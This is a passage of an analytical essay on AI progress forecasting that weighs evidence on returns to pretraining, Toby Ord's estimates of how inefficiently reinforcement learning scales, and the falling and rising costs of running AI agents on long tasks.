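Meta's largest model of 2025, Llama 4 Behemoth, is much weaker evidence. Meta delayed its release, so it had no market price. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) gives the main estimate of its compute, a lower bound of three times GPT-4's, or about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP if GPT-4 used as much as Claude 3 Opus. Behemoth did not clearly outperform the best competing models on benchmarks. But a delay has many possible causes, and one developer's disappointing model isn't enough to distinguish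 a bad training recipe from poor returns to size.

The same problem affects Grok 4, which xAI trained for around $500 million, according to Epoch AI. Transformer reported that Grok 4 had more pretraining than any earlier model but wasn't much better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4. Some observers blamed xAI's methods, and Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology said that the company "kind of tried to brute force their way to a result". Both cases show that compute doesn't make up for weak training methods, which developers already knew.

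Each earlier whole-numbered GPT had used about a hundred times the training compute of its predecessor, but Epoch AI judged that GPT-5's final training run very likely used less compute than GPT-4.5's. It gave no FLOP figure and called the exact numbers uncertain. Epoch AI also estimated that OpenAI's spending on all research compute, including experiments, rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025, so developing GPT-5 probably took more compute overall than developing GPT-4.5.

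OpenAI could have bought a larger pretraining run for GPT-5, but it chose a smaller one and got a much better model than GPT-4.5. It reported that GPT-5 scored 74.9% on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 38.0% for GPT-4.5, and that the version with extended reasoning scored 88.4% on GPQA, compared with 71.4%. Part of this gain comes from GPT-5 thinking for longer before it answers, which raises inference compute.

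### Why laboratories stopped building bigger

One explanation is that the scaling law itself stopped holding. In that case, returns to compute fell, and every subsequent date in a forecast would move later. The evidence for this explanation is poor, because OpenAI has not disclosed enough for outsiders to compare GPT-4.5's loss with what the scaling law predicts, and the indirect checks found no collapse.

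A shortage of text could have weakened returns without breaking the scaling law. Axios reported that the newest models already used nearly all the data available on the public internet. If a developer at 10²⁶ FLOP had only 18 trillion tokens, it would have to spend the next tenfold increase in compute entirely on parameters. Under the fit by Besiroglu and colleagues, the loss would still improve by about seven eighths as much as it would with unlimited text. The tenfold increase after that would bring a gain about 40% smaller than with unlimited text. Unless good text ran out well before 18 trillion tokens, a shortage is unlikely to explain GPT-4.5's reception, though it could matter for runs later in the decade.

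Another possibility is that the scaling law held but the improvements were not very useful. GPT-4.5's clearest lead over o3-mini was in recalling facts, and OpenAI also stressed its writing and its sense of what users want. Little of that helps a company automate AI research. A forecaster who accepts this should raise the level of capability the milestone requires, because some of the score gains from bigger runs don't count towards it. If the required horizon doubles, the forecast date moves later by one doubling time, or about six months with a doubling time of 170 days.

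GPT-4.5's usefulness depended heavily on the customer. Aaron Levie, whose company Box tested the model, told Axios that it was about 20% better at extracting the right information from very large data sets, and that a bank or a large law firm would pay five or ten times more for that. Chen argued more broadly that a model needs knowledge before it can learn to reason with it. If he is right, GPT-4.5, which was sold without reasoning, shows only part of the value of a larger pretraining run. Sceptics could fairly reply that OpenAI then had strong reason to turn its biggest model into a reasoning model, but didn't.

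Epoch AI's reply to the sceptics is that later training became a cheaper way to improve models than pretraining. Until 2024, laboratories typically spent a hundred times as much compute on pretraining as on everything after it. Then they found reinforcement learning techniques that made tripling the later stage at least as useful as tripling pretraining. In Epoch AI's illustrative example, a model has $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of later training. Tripling the later stage would cost an extra $4 million, while tripling pretraining would cost an extra $400 million for about the same improvement. Epoch AI estimated that the new techniques could match the old result with only $20 million of pretraining. It called this saving rough because the data are limited and the figure varies by benchmark.

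Applying those techniques to a model as large as GPT-4.5 would have been slow because each trial takes longer and costs more on a bigger model. OpenAI also lacked enough good training tasks, and Anthropic's models were consistently beating its models at coding. OpenAI therefore scaled RL as far as it could on a smaller model and released GPT-5.

Chips were also scarce. Josh You told Transformer that OpenAI had about 500,000 chips at the start of 2025, and that a 10²⁷ FLOP run, which GPT-5 would have needed to keep up the old pattern, would have taken at least 200,000 of them and probably more. That would have tied up around half the company's chips for three months. OpenAI was already using most of its compute for other work, and Epoch AI reported that in 2024 the largest part went to experiments.

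Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former chief research officer, wrote in posts reported by Axios that because o1 was better than GPT-4.5 on most problems, pretraining "isn't the optimal place to spend compute in 2025". He added that pretraining was not dead but on hold until reasoning caught up. Epoch AI's index of general capability is consistent with his view. Its frontier has risen by 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared, compared with 6 for models without reasoning. Greenblatt drew a more pessimistic conclusion in Redwood Research's August 2025 post. He took the apparent lack of a substantially better pretrained model underneath GPT-5 as some evidence that OpenAI considered further pretraining a weak investment compared with RL.

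These two views are compatible. Spending on pretraining can bring lower returns than spending on RL in one year, then become worthwhile again after developers have used up the cheap gains from RL. Epoch AI cited an estimate that laboratories could scale RL compute tenfold every four months. At that rate, RL compute that started at 1% of the pretraining budget would match it in eight months, and tripling RL would then no longer be cheap. Epoch AI therefore expected this growth rate to last not much more than a year and predicted GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5.

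If the labs were spending where additional compute earned the most, the forecasting assumption affected is the growth of training compute, and only temporarily. According to Epoch AI, most of the best models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its compute, or growth of at most about 1.6-fold a year. The largest runs grew 5-fold a year over the same period. Time horizons still rose on schedule, so better methods and RL must have supplied most of the progress. A forecaster who attributes that progress to compute will underestimate how fast methods were improving, and may also miss the gain still available when the best models catch up in size.

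This explanation fits GPT-5 best because it accounts for a smaller run producing a better model, which a broken scaling law would not. The complaint about usefulness is partly valid for models that don't reason. The complaint was harder to settle in 2025 because nobody had released a model that combined a much larger pretraining run with mature RL.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic probably did so in spring 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours described Claude models' scores on Anthropic's in-house version of Epoch AI's capability index. The scores had risen steadily for two years, and then Mythos gained about six months' worth of progress in three months. Its successor, released as Mythos 5 and Fable 5 after roughly two more months of work, improved at about the earlier rate, even though Anthropic's staff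 had been using Mythos heavily in their research.

Wiblin's preferred explanation is that Anthropic pretrained a new model from scratch, larger than any before it, and that this moved the company ahead of schedule once. He repeats a rumour, which he calls "word on the street", that Mythos has perhaps five times as many parameters as the previous Opus models. Even if that is right, the increase in training compute is uncertain. Compute would be five times larger if Anthropic kept the amount of text the same, and 25 times larger if it followed the equal-scaling rule of Hoffmann and colleagues, which increases text in proportion to parameters.

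If Wiblin is right about the cause, pretraining still helped, and the worry that larger runs bring no useful gains looks much weaker. The effect on dates is limited, though. He expects every company to train a new largest-ever model every year or two as chips become available, with a similar jump each time. An extra three months of progress every 12 to 24 months amounts to 12% to 25% faster progress on average, which would shorten a 170-day doubling time to between 136 and 151 days. That speedup is worth including in a forecast, but it is far smaller than the doubling of speed that the Mythos result first suggested.

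Wiblin stressed that he was reading two data points two months apart. But METR later found that the acceleration at Anthropic began in October 2025, months before Mythos, and that faster growth in training compute did not explain it. The return to the old rate after Mythos may therefore have been a short lull or noise in the index. Some of the jump may also have come from AI helping with the research, since Anthropic's engineers already had capable coding agents while building Mythos. So it would be a mistake to credit all three extra months to pretraining.

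## Training curves for reinforcement learning

In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (October 2025), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord argued that developers could not keep scaling RL cheaply for much longer. He estimated that RL compute has to grow 10,000-fold to match the gain from 100 times more inference compute. Scaling had been cheap, in his view, only because developers started with so little RL. Ord took the central numbers from a few charts that OpenAI had published, and the University of Oxford lists the essay as a preprint without peer review.

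### The o1 and o3 charts

When OpenAI announced o1, it published two charts of accuracy on AIME, the mathematics competition, one against RL compute and the other against inference compute. Both horizontal axes are logarithmic, but OpenAI had removed the numbers. Ord read each axis as covering a hundredfold range.

On the inference chart, accuracy rises from about 20% to about 80%, or 30 points for each tenfold increase in compute. Ord found similar increases for Anthropic's first reasoning model on another version of AIME, and for several OpenAI models on the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-1. On the RL chart, accuracy rises only from about 33% to about 66%, or 16 to 17 points per tenfold increase. The RL line is roughly half as steep, so going from 20% to 80% takes 10,000 times as much RL compute, compared with 100 times as much inference compute.

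He got a longer stretch of the curve from a chart in OpenAI's launch video for o3. The chart covers three tenfold increases in RL training for o1 and one more for o3. Accuracy on a different version of AIME rises from about 26% to 88% over the whole range.

Ord's 10,000 is a round number. Fitting a straight line to his readings of the charts gives about 4,300 for o1 and 7,400 for o3. An S-shaped curve is more realistic because accuracy can't exceed 100%, and it gives about 11,000 for o1 and 4,500 for o3. By any of these figures, RL compute is far less efficient than inference compute, at least on AIME.

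Ord also compared finished models. OpenAI trained o3 with about ten times as much RL as o1. If performance rises half as steeply with RL as with tokens, o1 should match o3 when it uses about three times as many tokens, and OpenAI's charts of performance against tokens fit that. o3 also needs about three times as many tokens to match GPT-5 on SWE-bench and GPQA Diamond. This comparison is weaker support because Ord has to assume that GPT-5 received ten times as much RL as o3, and GPT-5 may have improved for other reasons.

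Pretraining compute grew a hundredfold between GPT generations. Ord cites estimates from Epoch AI and a 2021 paper by Jones that matching 100 times more training compute takes about 1,000 times more inference compute. Since each tenfold increase in inference compute corresponds to a hundredfold increase in RL compute, he concluded that one GPT-sized jump would take roughly a millionfold increase in RL compute.

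The millionfold estimate is much less certain than the 10,000-fold one. It combines two rough conversion rates, and errors in either change the exponent. If RL needed 1.5 times as many tenfold increases in compute as inference, instead of twice as many, the estimate would be about 32,000-fold. The calculation also assumes that progress on competition mathematics, where RL works unusually well, represents progress in general.

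### The price of the next tenfold increase

Such large increases were affordable while RL took a tiny share of training compute. If RL compute is a fraction $r$ of pretraining compute, ten times more RL multiplies total training compute by

$$\frac{1+10r}{1+r}$$

In Ord's example, the step from o1 to o3 might have raised total training compute from 1.01 to 1.1 times pretraining compute. Few companies disclose how much compute they actually use for RL relative to pretraining, but the Chinese developer DeepSeek is an exception. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) reports that RL for DeepSeek's R1-Zero model took 100,000 GPU-hours, or 3.75% of the pretraining compute.

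| RL compute as a share of pretraining | Total before (pretraining = 1) | Total after ten times more RL | Increase in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (Ord's illustration for o1) | 1.01 | 1.10 | 1.1× |
| 3.75% (DeepSeek-R1-Zero) | 1.04 | 1.38 | 1.3× |
| 10% | 1.10 | 2.00 | 1.8× |
| 100% (parity) | 2.00 | 11.00 | 5.5× |
| 1,000% | 11.00 | 101.00 | 9.2× |

Ord dated parity between RL and pretraining compute to July 2025, when a chart in xAI's launch video for Grok 4 suggested that the two were about equal. He thought OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had not quite reached parity but were probably close. One more tenfold increase in RL compute might therefore bring another jump in reasoning beyond GPT-5, and he called that "the end of the line for cheap RL-scaling".

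By his estimate, RL compute had already grown about a millionfold while at most doubling total training compute. Another millionfold increase would multiply the total by about a million. xAI trained Grok 4 on 200,000 chips, so this would require about a million new data centres with that many chips each, and five years of the world's electricity to run them.

Ord's exchange rates imply that developers should use three times as much compute for pretraining as for RL. On his numbers, scaling up RL tenfold is worth only about as much as scaling up pretraining 2.2 times, and when the two start with equal compute, it takes about eight times as much additional compute. xAI nevertheless used as much compute for RL as for pretraining when it trained Grok 4. It may have expected better returns than Ord did, wanted skills that pretraining doesn't teach, or used too much compute on RL. Grok 4's modest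 lead over its competitors doesn't show which explanation is right.

RL looks more favorable when compared with longer thinking. Once RL uses as much compute as pretraining, scaling it up tenfold requires a one-time addition of nine times the pretraining compute. Getting the same gain from longer thinking means tripling the compute for every use. RL therefore takes less compute overall if running the model over its lifetime takes more than about 4.5 times its pretraining compute. Ord says that leading developers already spend more on running their models than on training them, so for a very popular model it may be worth scaling RL past that point.

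### One signal per attempt

Earlier in October, Ord's essay *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) had explained why RL might be so inefficient. Ord counts bits of information, where one bit is what you learn from the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.

In pretraining, the model sees the correct next token after each prediction. There are around 100,000 possible tokens, so this gives it at most about 16 bits of information. Ord estimated about 3 bits for most of training, because a partly trained model can already guess much of the text. In RL on checkable tasks, the model writes a whole attempt before it learns whether it succeeded, which gives it at most one bit. DeepSeek's R1 used about 12,000 tokens on each AIME problem, so it received less than a ten-thousandth of a bit per token. For software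 tasks that take a person an hour or two, Ord guessed that each attempt would use a million output tokens, which gives less than a millionth of a bit per token.

The success or failure of an attempt provides at most one bit of information, reaching that maximum only when the model succeeds half the time. The average falls to 0.47 bits at a 90% success rate and 0.08 bits at 99%. Attempts therefore provide less information as a developer turns a fairly reliable model into the very reliable one that many commercial uses need.

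Ord cautioned that these figures are upper limits on how much a model could learn, so it may learn less. He also noted that graders can sometimes give partial credit, which carries more information. In addition, he considered a bit about whether an attempt worked more useful than a bit about the exact wording of a hasty website comment.

The information argument also doesn't explain the slope on its own. If RL taught a model less per token by a constant factor throughout training, its curve would sit further right on a logarithmic chart but be just as steep. The slope falls only if information per token keeps dropping during training, which can happen when attempts get longer. If their length grows in proportion to the number of training steps, compute grows with the square of the number of steps, so a hundredfold increase in compute allows only ten times as many steps. The curve is then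 half as steep as it would be with attempts of constant length. Developers who can keep attempts short may therefore recover some of the slope.

Ord's best guess was that RL succeeded despite all this by teaching narrow skills deeply and little outside them. He expected progress on targeted benchmarks to mean less than it did in the years of pretraining. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) provide some support in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*. They trained two models, of 12 and 14 billion parameters, on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both got better at mathematics, but on many other tasks one improved while the other got worse. Such evidence affects how high a benchmark score forecasters should require before expecting a model to do real work.

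### Better methods and their ceilings

In *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (February 2026), Epoch AI agreed that for tasks a model can already solve by thinking longer, more inference often seems a better use of compute than more RL. It doubted the 10,000-fold figure because OpenAI's axes have no numbers, Ord estimated slopes from very few points, and details that outsiders can't see often change scaling trends. OpenAI also had little reason to make RL efficient while it cost so little, and Epoch AI thought later algorithms and better training tasks had probably steepened the curve.

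A steeper curve would greatly change Ord's numbers because the slope is in the exponent. If RL's line were twice as steep, it would match inference's. The 10,000-fold increase would then become 100-fold, and the millionfold increase for a GPT-sized jump would become 1,000-fold.

Epoch AI's example of a steeper curve comes from the study by Khatri and colleagues, who were mostly at Meta and US universities. They spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours comparing ways to do RL, mainly on a model with 8 billion parameters and a set of mathematics problems. They described the share of held-out problems that the model solves, $R$, as a function of RL compute $C$:

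$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^{B}}$$

Here $R_0$ is the starting pass rate, $A$ is the ceiling the curve approaches, $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute at which the model has made half its possible gain, and $B$ sets the steepness.

The combined recipe, ScaleRL, had a ceiling of 0.61, with a margin of about 0.02 across three repeated runs, and beat the published recipes it was compared with. On the largest run, which used 100,000 GPU-hours, a curve fitted to the first 50,000 closely predicted the rest. Most design choices changed only how quickly the model approached its ceiling, but a few raised the ceiling itself. In an earlier version of the recipe, for example, more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised it from 0.52 to 0.61.

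According to Epoch AI, ScaleRL's curve is more than twice as steep as that of GRPO, a common older method. This supports the reply to Ord, although Epoch AI acknowledged that the runs were far smaller than OpenAI's. In total, they used 400,000 GPU-hours, equal to two hours on 200,000 chips, the number xAI used for Grok 4.

The same equation also implies that gains from RL compute level off. With the steepness of about 2 that Khatri and colleagues report for ScaleRL, a fourfold increase in compute takes the model from 20% to 80% of its possible gain. Another fivefold increase takes it to 99%, after which more compute adds almost nothing. Ord's straight line, by contrast, keeps rising. If large-scale RL behaves like this experiment, the forecast depends much more on how fast developers can raise the ceiling on gains than on the slope.

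A larger model, with about 17 billion parameters active at a time, had a much higher performance ceiling and surpassed the 8-billion-parameter model using a sixth of the RL compute. Letting the model write answers of up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 slowed its early progress but raised its ceiling. More varied training tasks might also raise the ceiling, since the main experiments trained repeatedly on one set of about 53,000 problems. Developers keep buying new tasks, so the ceiling in this setup is probably weak evidence of theirs.

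It's also hard to tell early in a run whether scores will level off. Cheng and colleagues found that a straight line and an S-shaped curve both fitted the first 200 steps of two RL runs almost perfectly. They then continued both runs to step 350, nearly doubling the compute. The run on mathematics alone stayed close to the straight line, but the run that mixed in coding problems flattened, and the straight line increasingly overpredicted its scores. Predictions for coding and planning tests were less reliable than those for mathematics. OpenAI's charts stop at o3, so they don't show whether its curve flattened later.

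Pretraining also changes the RL curve. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) used chess because they could repeat the whole training process with little compute. They pretrained small models on human games and then applied RL on chess puzzles, in 36 combinations of pretraining and RL. Models pretrained on more text gained more from each tenfold increase in RL compute, and a model with a billion parameters showed the same pattern in mathematics. A slope measured on one generation's pretrained model may therefore understate how much RL can improve a larger one.

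Shen and colleagues also looked for the best way to divide a fixed budget between pretraining and RL. For their model with 20 million parameters, the best share for RL rose from 5% to 32% as the budget grew. Their fitted formula put it at about 20% for a model of 50 million parameters and 28% for one of 680 million. Ord's exchange rates imply a similar share, a quarter, though chess models this small are weak evidence about frontier training. Both results suggest that once RL has caught up with pretraining, the two should grow roughly in step.

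### Tasks that longer thinking can't reach

Ord's exchange rate assumes that a model could reach the same score through either more RL training or more inference compute. But some tasks are beyond a model however long it thinks, so no amount of inference compute can replace the RL. Epoch AI made this point about many of METR's tasks, which it said RL had made possible for the first time. If the exchange rate held everywhere, a version of Grok 4 with 10,000 times less RL could match the released model by using 100 times more inference compute. Ord did not test such a case, and a match seems unlikely on long software tasks.

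Ord answers that RL unlocks harder tasks largely by teaching a model to use much longer chains of thought well, so users still have to pay for them. Epoch AI agreed with him on this. The dispute is therefore about how much the next tenfold increase in RL is worth. If it opens up new kinds of work, a developer might be willing to pay 5.5 times as much for training.

Small experiments give this reply partial support. Cheng and colleagues gave their 14-billion-parameter model 1,024 attempts at each problem and measured the share of problems it solved at least once. On a planning task called BoxNet, RL on mathematics raised that share from 34% to 51%. More often, especially in mathematics, RL improved the first attempt but reduced the share solved in 1,024. The model became more consistent and less varied, using 2.7 distinct strategies on a typical question after RL, compared with 3.2 before.

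Shen and colleagues saw a similar mixture in chess. On easy puzzles, RL mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already preferred. On hard puzzles, it sometimes raised the probability of a correct move that had started below 5%, but it also reinforced wrong moves. RL barely improved the larger models' results when they had 16 attempts at each puzzle.

In both studies, the gains came mainly on tasks where the model had rarely succeeded before. Those tasks matter most for automating research, so I expect the reply to be stronger for frontier agents than the average result suggests. However, many short attempts are not equivalent to one long attempt, and neither experiment came close to frontier scale.

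### When the slowdown would come

Ord's estimate covers returns to compute once RL uses as much compute as pretraining. It can't explain disappointing progress in 2025, because most developers still used little compute for RL that year, and RL should have sped progress up. A forecaster who accepts the estimate should keep the measured doubling time for the near future and use a longer one after that.

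How much the doubling time lengthens after parity depends on how fast RL compute was growing before it. Suppose the 170-day doubling time Greenblatt expected includes the benefit of a tenfold increase in RL compute each year. At parity, RL compute can grow only as fast as total training compute, which Kwa assumed to be 2.6-fold a year. With Ord's exchange rates and everything else fixed, the doubling time would lengthen to about 206 days, and five doublings after parity would take six months longer. If RL compute had been growing a hundredfold each year, the doubling time would be about 323 days. That case is probably too pessimistic, because it attributes almost no progress to better methods.

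In an online discussion of his essays in 2026, Ord said he expected only a little slowing in 2026 and appreciable slowing from 2027. He thought RL compute could grow roughly tenfold before it matched pretraining, and he inferred from the size of GPT-4.5 that developers could afford another tenfold increase after that. He also expected that METR's time horizons might keep rising because developers could spend more on inference for each task. Rapid progress in 2026 is therefore only weak evidence against his forecast.

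Meta's 2026 results fit Ord's assumptions fairly well. Meta released its model Muse Spark in April, and Fortune (2026) reported the company's claim that RL now delivered "smooth, predictable gains". Meta's charts show success on the training problems, whether in one attempt or in 16, rising in a straight line against the logarithm of RL steps. This means that each further gain of the same size, though predictable, takes several times as many steps as the last, as Ord assumed. The charts cover training problems, so they don't show how well the gains carried over to new tasks.

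According to *Life After Llama*, an article on the DeepLearning.AI site, Meta penalised Muse Spark during RL for using too many reasoning tokens. If such a penalty preserves most of the gains, RL needn't make every answer longer, which would weaken one reason for the shallow slope.

Larger pretraining runs could also postpone parity. If Anthropic pretrained a much bigger model for Claude Mythos Preview, as Wiblin believes, the same amount of RL is now a smaller share of its total training cost. A developer in that position can keep scaling RL for a while longer without raising the total much. The absolute cost of RL doesn't fall, so this works only as long as the company's budget keeps growing.

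The research speed-up that METR estimated at Anthropic affects algorithmic progress, not Ord's claim about compute, but it could still cancel that claim's effect on dates. If RL had been growing tenfold a year, a research speed-up of 1.7 times would shorten the doubling time from 206 days to about 161, slightly shorter than before parity. If RL had been growing a hundredfold a year, the doubling time would fall only from 323 days to about 311, because there would be so little algorithmic progress left to speed up.

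## The cost of running models on long tasks

Ord argued that RL improves models mostly by teaching them to use longer answers. If so, the extra length makes every run cost more. In October 2025 he estimated how much of the gain from an early reasoning model came with this recurring cost. He used Epoch AI's benchmark data to compare Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which reasons before it answers, with the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which he assumed was its starting point.

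Two researchers at Epoch AI had already compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with its thinking switched off, to the older model. They suggested that RL and longer thinking each supplied about half of the gain. But even with thinking off, the newer model wrote answers about twice as long, so some of the gain they credited to RL came from length. To correct for this, Ord plotted Claude 3.7 Sonnet's scores against the number of tokens it used, which gave a nearly straight line on a logarithmic axis, and read off the score at the older model's answer length. Any lead over the older model at that length comes from training alone, and the rest of the gain comes from longer answers.

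| Benchmark | Gain at the same answer length | Further gain from longer answers | Share from longer answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 (competition mathematics) | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME (harder competition mathematics) | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

The longer answers used up to 30 times as many tokens on MATH and more than 10 times as many on GPQA Diamond.

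These shares measure how much of the gain requires paying for extra tokens on every question. They don't mean that the older model would have made most of the gain if Anthropic had let it write more, because RL taught the newer model to use the extra tokens well. The estimate covers only one pair of models. Ord found that the gain from training alone was much smaller than the gain from length, whether he used straight lines or S-shaped curves.

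The split matters because a developer trains a model once but uses compute every time the model runs. Suppose a developer uses as much compute to run a model as it used to pretrain it. Raising RL from 1% to 10% of pretraining compute then adds less than 5% to total compute, but making every answer 30 times longer multiplies the total by about 15.

*What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?* (Wiblin, 2026) gives the limited supply of chips as a reason to expect slower progress in 2026 and 2027. Wiblin attributes more than two-thirds of the gain in model performance to longer thinking. He argues that companies could go from no thinking time to a minute of it, but that the world doesn't have enough chips to go on to 10 or 100 minutes for ordinary questions. If so, much of the improvement in 2024 and 2025 was a one-off.

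### What an hour of agent work costs

METR's time horizons measure the best performance a model can reach, regardless of cost. METR keeps running each model until its performance levels off, and sometimes far beyond that, so its total spending doesn't show the minimum cost of reaching that performance. Ord's *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* instead uses a chart METR published with its GPT-5 results, which plots the horizon each model reaches against the money spent on a task. Ord defines an agent's hourly cost as the cost of attempting a task divided by the time a person would need for it.

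Both axes of the chart are logarithmic, so points with the same hourly cost lie on a diagonal line with a slope of 1, and lines for lower hourly costs are further left. For each model, Ord drew the leftmost diagonal that touches its curve. The model's hourly cost is lowest where they touch, a point he called the "sweet spot". Past that point, spending 1% more extends the horizon by less than 1%. He also marked a "saturation point", where spending 10% more extends the horizon by only 1%, and admitted that this threshold was somewhat arbitrary.

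| Worker | Cheapest rate per hour | Rate on longer tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Human software engineer | $120 | Roughly the same |
| o3 | $40 | $350 at its full horizon of 1.5 hours |
| GPT-5 | Not stated | $13 on 45-minute tasks, $120 on 2-hour tasks |
| Grok 4 | $0.40 | $13 where its curve flattens |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $0.40 | Not stated |

These rates are per attempt, and a model fails half the tasks at its 50% horizon. One o3 attempt at a 1.5-hour task costs $525, compared with $180 for an engineer. If a company could spot failures for free and each attempt had an independent 50% chance of success, it would spend $1,050 on average to get the task done. In practice, retries help less. Wiblin reported METR's rule of thumb that at this horizon a model always completes about a third of the tasks, sometimes completes another third, and never completes the rest.

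Among the models on the chart, those with longer horizons tended to have higher hourly costs, both at their cheapest points and at saturation. Ord took this as moderate evidence that the hourly cost of agents was rising exponentially. If so, part of METR's trend came from unsustainable growth in spending, and practical uses would fall further behind the trend.

Ord was puzzled that OpenAI's models looked so much more expensive than Anthropic's and xAI's. METR's page suggested that the OpenAI prices were still estimates based on o1, and he thought the true costs could be several times lower. If o3's true cost were a third of the estimate, its hourly rate at full horizon would be about $117, roughly the same as an engineer's. A later METR chart that counts tokens instead of dollars shows a smaller gap between OpenAI's models and the others, which fits this explanation.

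The rising trend is less certain than the price range. Ord had data on only a handful of models and did not plot their costs against release dates or fit a trend line. Some models also submitted their answers only at the last moment, so their curves jumped at the end and it was hard to tell where the curves flattened.

### The falling price of a fixed capability

All the models in Ord's analysis were among the best available when they came out. Epoch AI pointed out in its February 2026 reply to him that a customer who waits can buy the same performance for much less. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to reach roughly 27% accuracy in April 2025. By December, GPT-5.2 needed only about 5 million. GPT-5.2 costs more per token, so the total cost fell less than the token count did, by about threefold in eight months,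 or about fivefold a year.

Epoch AI estimated very roughly that costs generally fall 5-fold to 10-fold each year. They fall because developers train small models to imitate the reasoning of large ones, teach models to reason more concisely, and run them on better chips with better software. Epoch AI said the fall might slow because very small models may never make good agents, however well developers train them, and because models trained by imitation tend to be brittle. Models trained this way also do particularly well on benchmarks, so benchmark prices may exaggerate how fast useful work gets cheaper.

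Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, found similar rates in a larger data set. They combined token prices from April 2024 to November 2025 with the number of tokens each model used on three benchmarks, then estimated how fast the price of reaching a given score fell. Their main estimates cover only models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and price.

| Benchmark | Yearly price fall at a fixed score | 90% interval | Data points |
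|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 5.3-fold | 2.4 to 11.5 | 53 |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 11.7-fold | 5.3 to 25.9 | 42 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software bugs) | 4.7-fold | 0.7 to 32.2 | 13 |

The software result matters most for automating AI research and is by far the weakest. Its interval includes values below 1, which would mean that prices rose. Including the less cost-efficient models lowers the software estimate to 1.6-fold. On GPQA Diamond, prices fell 31-fold a year for the highest scores but only 1.7-fold for the lowest, so new and expensive capabilities may get cheaper faster than the average rate.

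Over the same period, the cost of running the best-scoring model on each benchmark rose between 3-fold and 18-fold a year. This cost can rise even while the price of inference falls. If the price falls 10-fold but the next small improvement takes 100 times as much inference, a record score costs 10 times as much as the last one. Gundlach and colleagues estimated that rising spending accounted for about half of the progress on GPQA Diamond among the cost-efficient models. On the other two benchmarks, controlling for price reduced the rate of progress by only 15% to 20%.

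Ord attributed 92% of the gain on a mathematics benchmark to longer answers, while Gundlach and colleagues attributed about 15% of the gain on the same benchmark to spending. The results are compatible because Ord counted tokens for two models released a few months apart, whereas Gundlach and colleagues counted dollars over a year and a half in which tokens got cheaper and methods improved. A forecaster who wants to know whether customers can afford further progress should give more weight to the dollar figure.

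Cheaper hardware accounted for only a small part of the fall in prices. Gundlach and colleagues assumed that the cost of a given amount of computation falls 30% a year, and removing that effect lowers the GPQA Diamond estimate from 5.3-fold to 3.7-fold. The hardware trend reversed in 2026. Wiblin reported in July that the rental price of an H100 chip had risen 50% since December because demand for AI agents was growing faster than the supply of chips.

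### The withdrawal by 80,000 Hours

According to Wiblin, Redwood Research analysed METR's time-horizon tasks and found that the cost of getting a model to complete a task had stayed at around 3% of the cost of hiring a person, even as the tasks got longer. In January, Wiblin had suggested that agents already cost about as much as engineers, in which case another tenfold increase in thinking time would be uneconomic. By July, after Redwood's analysis, he had decided to "partially or significantly walk back" that argument.

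His explanation was that models write hundreds or thousands of times more tokens than they did several years ago mainly because people give them bigger tasks, which also take people longer. The total bill can therefore grow quickly while the agent's cost relative to a person's stays the same, and only a rise in that ratio would bring agents closer to being uneconomic. A fall in the price per token also helped keep costs down.

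Ord's figure of $350 for o3 is nearly three times the human rate, far above Redwood Research's 3%. The gap probably comes partly from the price estimates and partly from where on the curve he measured. His highest rates come from the point where extra spending brings almost no improvement. Grok 4 costs 11% of the human rate where its curve flattens and 0.3% at its cheapest point, so the Redwood Research figure is well within the range on Ord's chart. The results do conflict on the trend, because a constant ratio of AI cost to human cost means that the hourly cost isn't rising.

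On benchmarks, by contrast, the record-setting model's cost is rising relative to a person's. It grows 3-fold to 18-fold a year, while a person's fee for taking a fixed-size test like GPQA Diamond does not rise that fast. But the model's cost started extremely low. The median price of running the whole test was $0.08 for models that were ever among the most cost-efficient, so the ratio of model cost to human cost could rise for years before it mattered.

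Wiblin concluded that the cost of longer thinking probably wouldn't constrain AI capabilities much in the next few years, though he cautioned that he was relying on one analysis of one benchmark. He listed this among five developments in 2026 that pointed to earlier AGI. After weighing them against contrary evidence, he shortened his timeline by about a year, but he didn't say how much of that came from cost.

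If agents cost 3% of what people do, a company could let them think roughly 30 times longer before they cost as much as a person. Wiblin called this a one-off opportunity, and its size depends on how much the time horizon still grows with spending. At Ord's saturation point, spending 30 times more would lengthen the horizon by at most about 40%, or half a doubling, which equals less than three months of progress at 170 days per doubling. If spending eight times more still doubled the horizon, the thirtyfold increase would equal about nine months of progress.

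### From first success to a price people will pay

The cost of running a model doesn't change how fast training compute grows or how much capability a given training run buys. It affects a forecast mainly through the affordability lag:

$$\text{lag (in years)} = \frac{\log(\text{starting cost} / \text{human cost})}{\log(\text{yearly price fall})}$$

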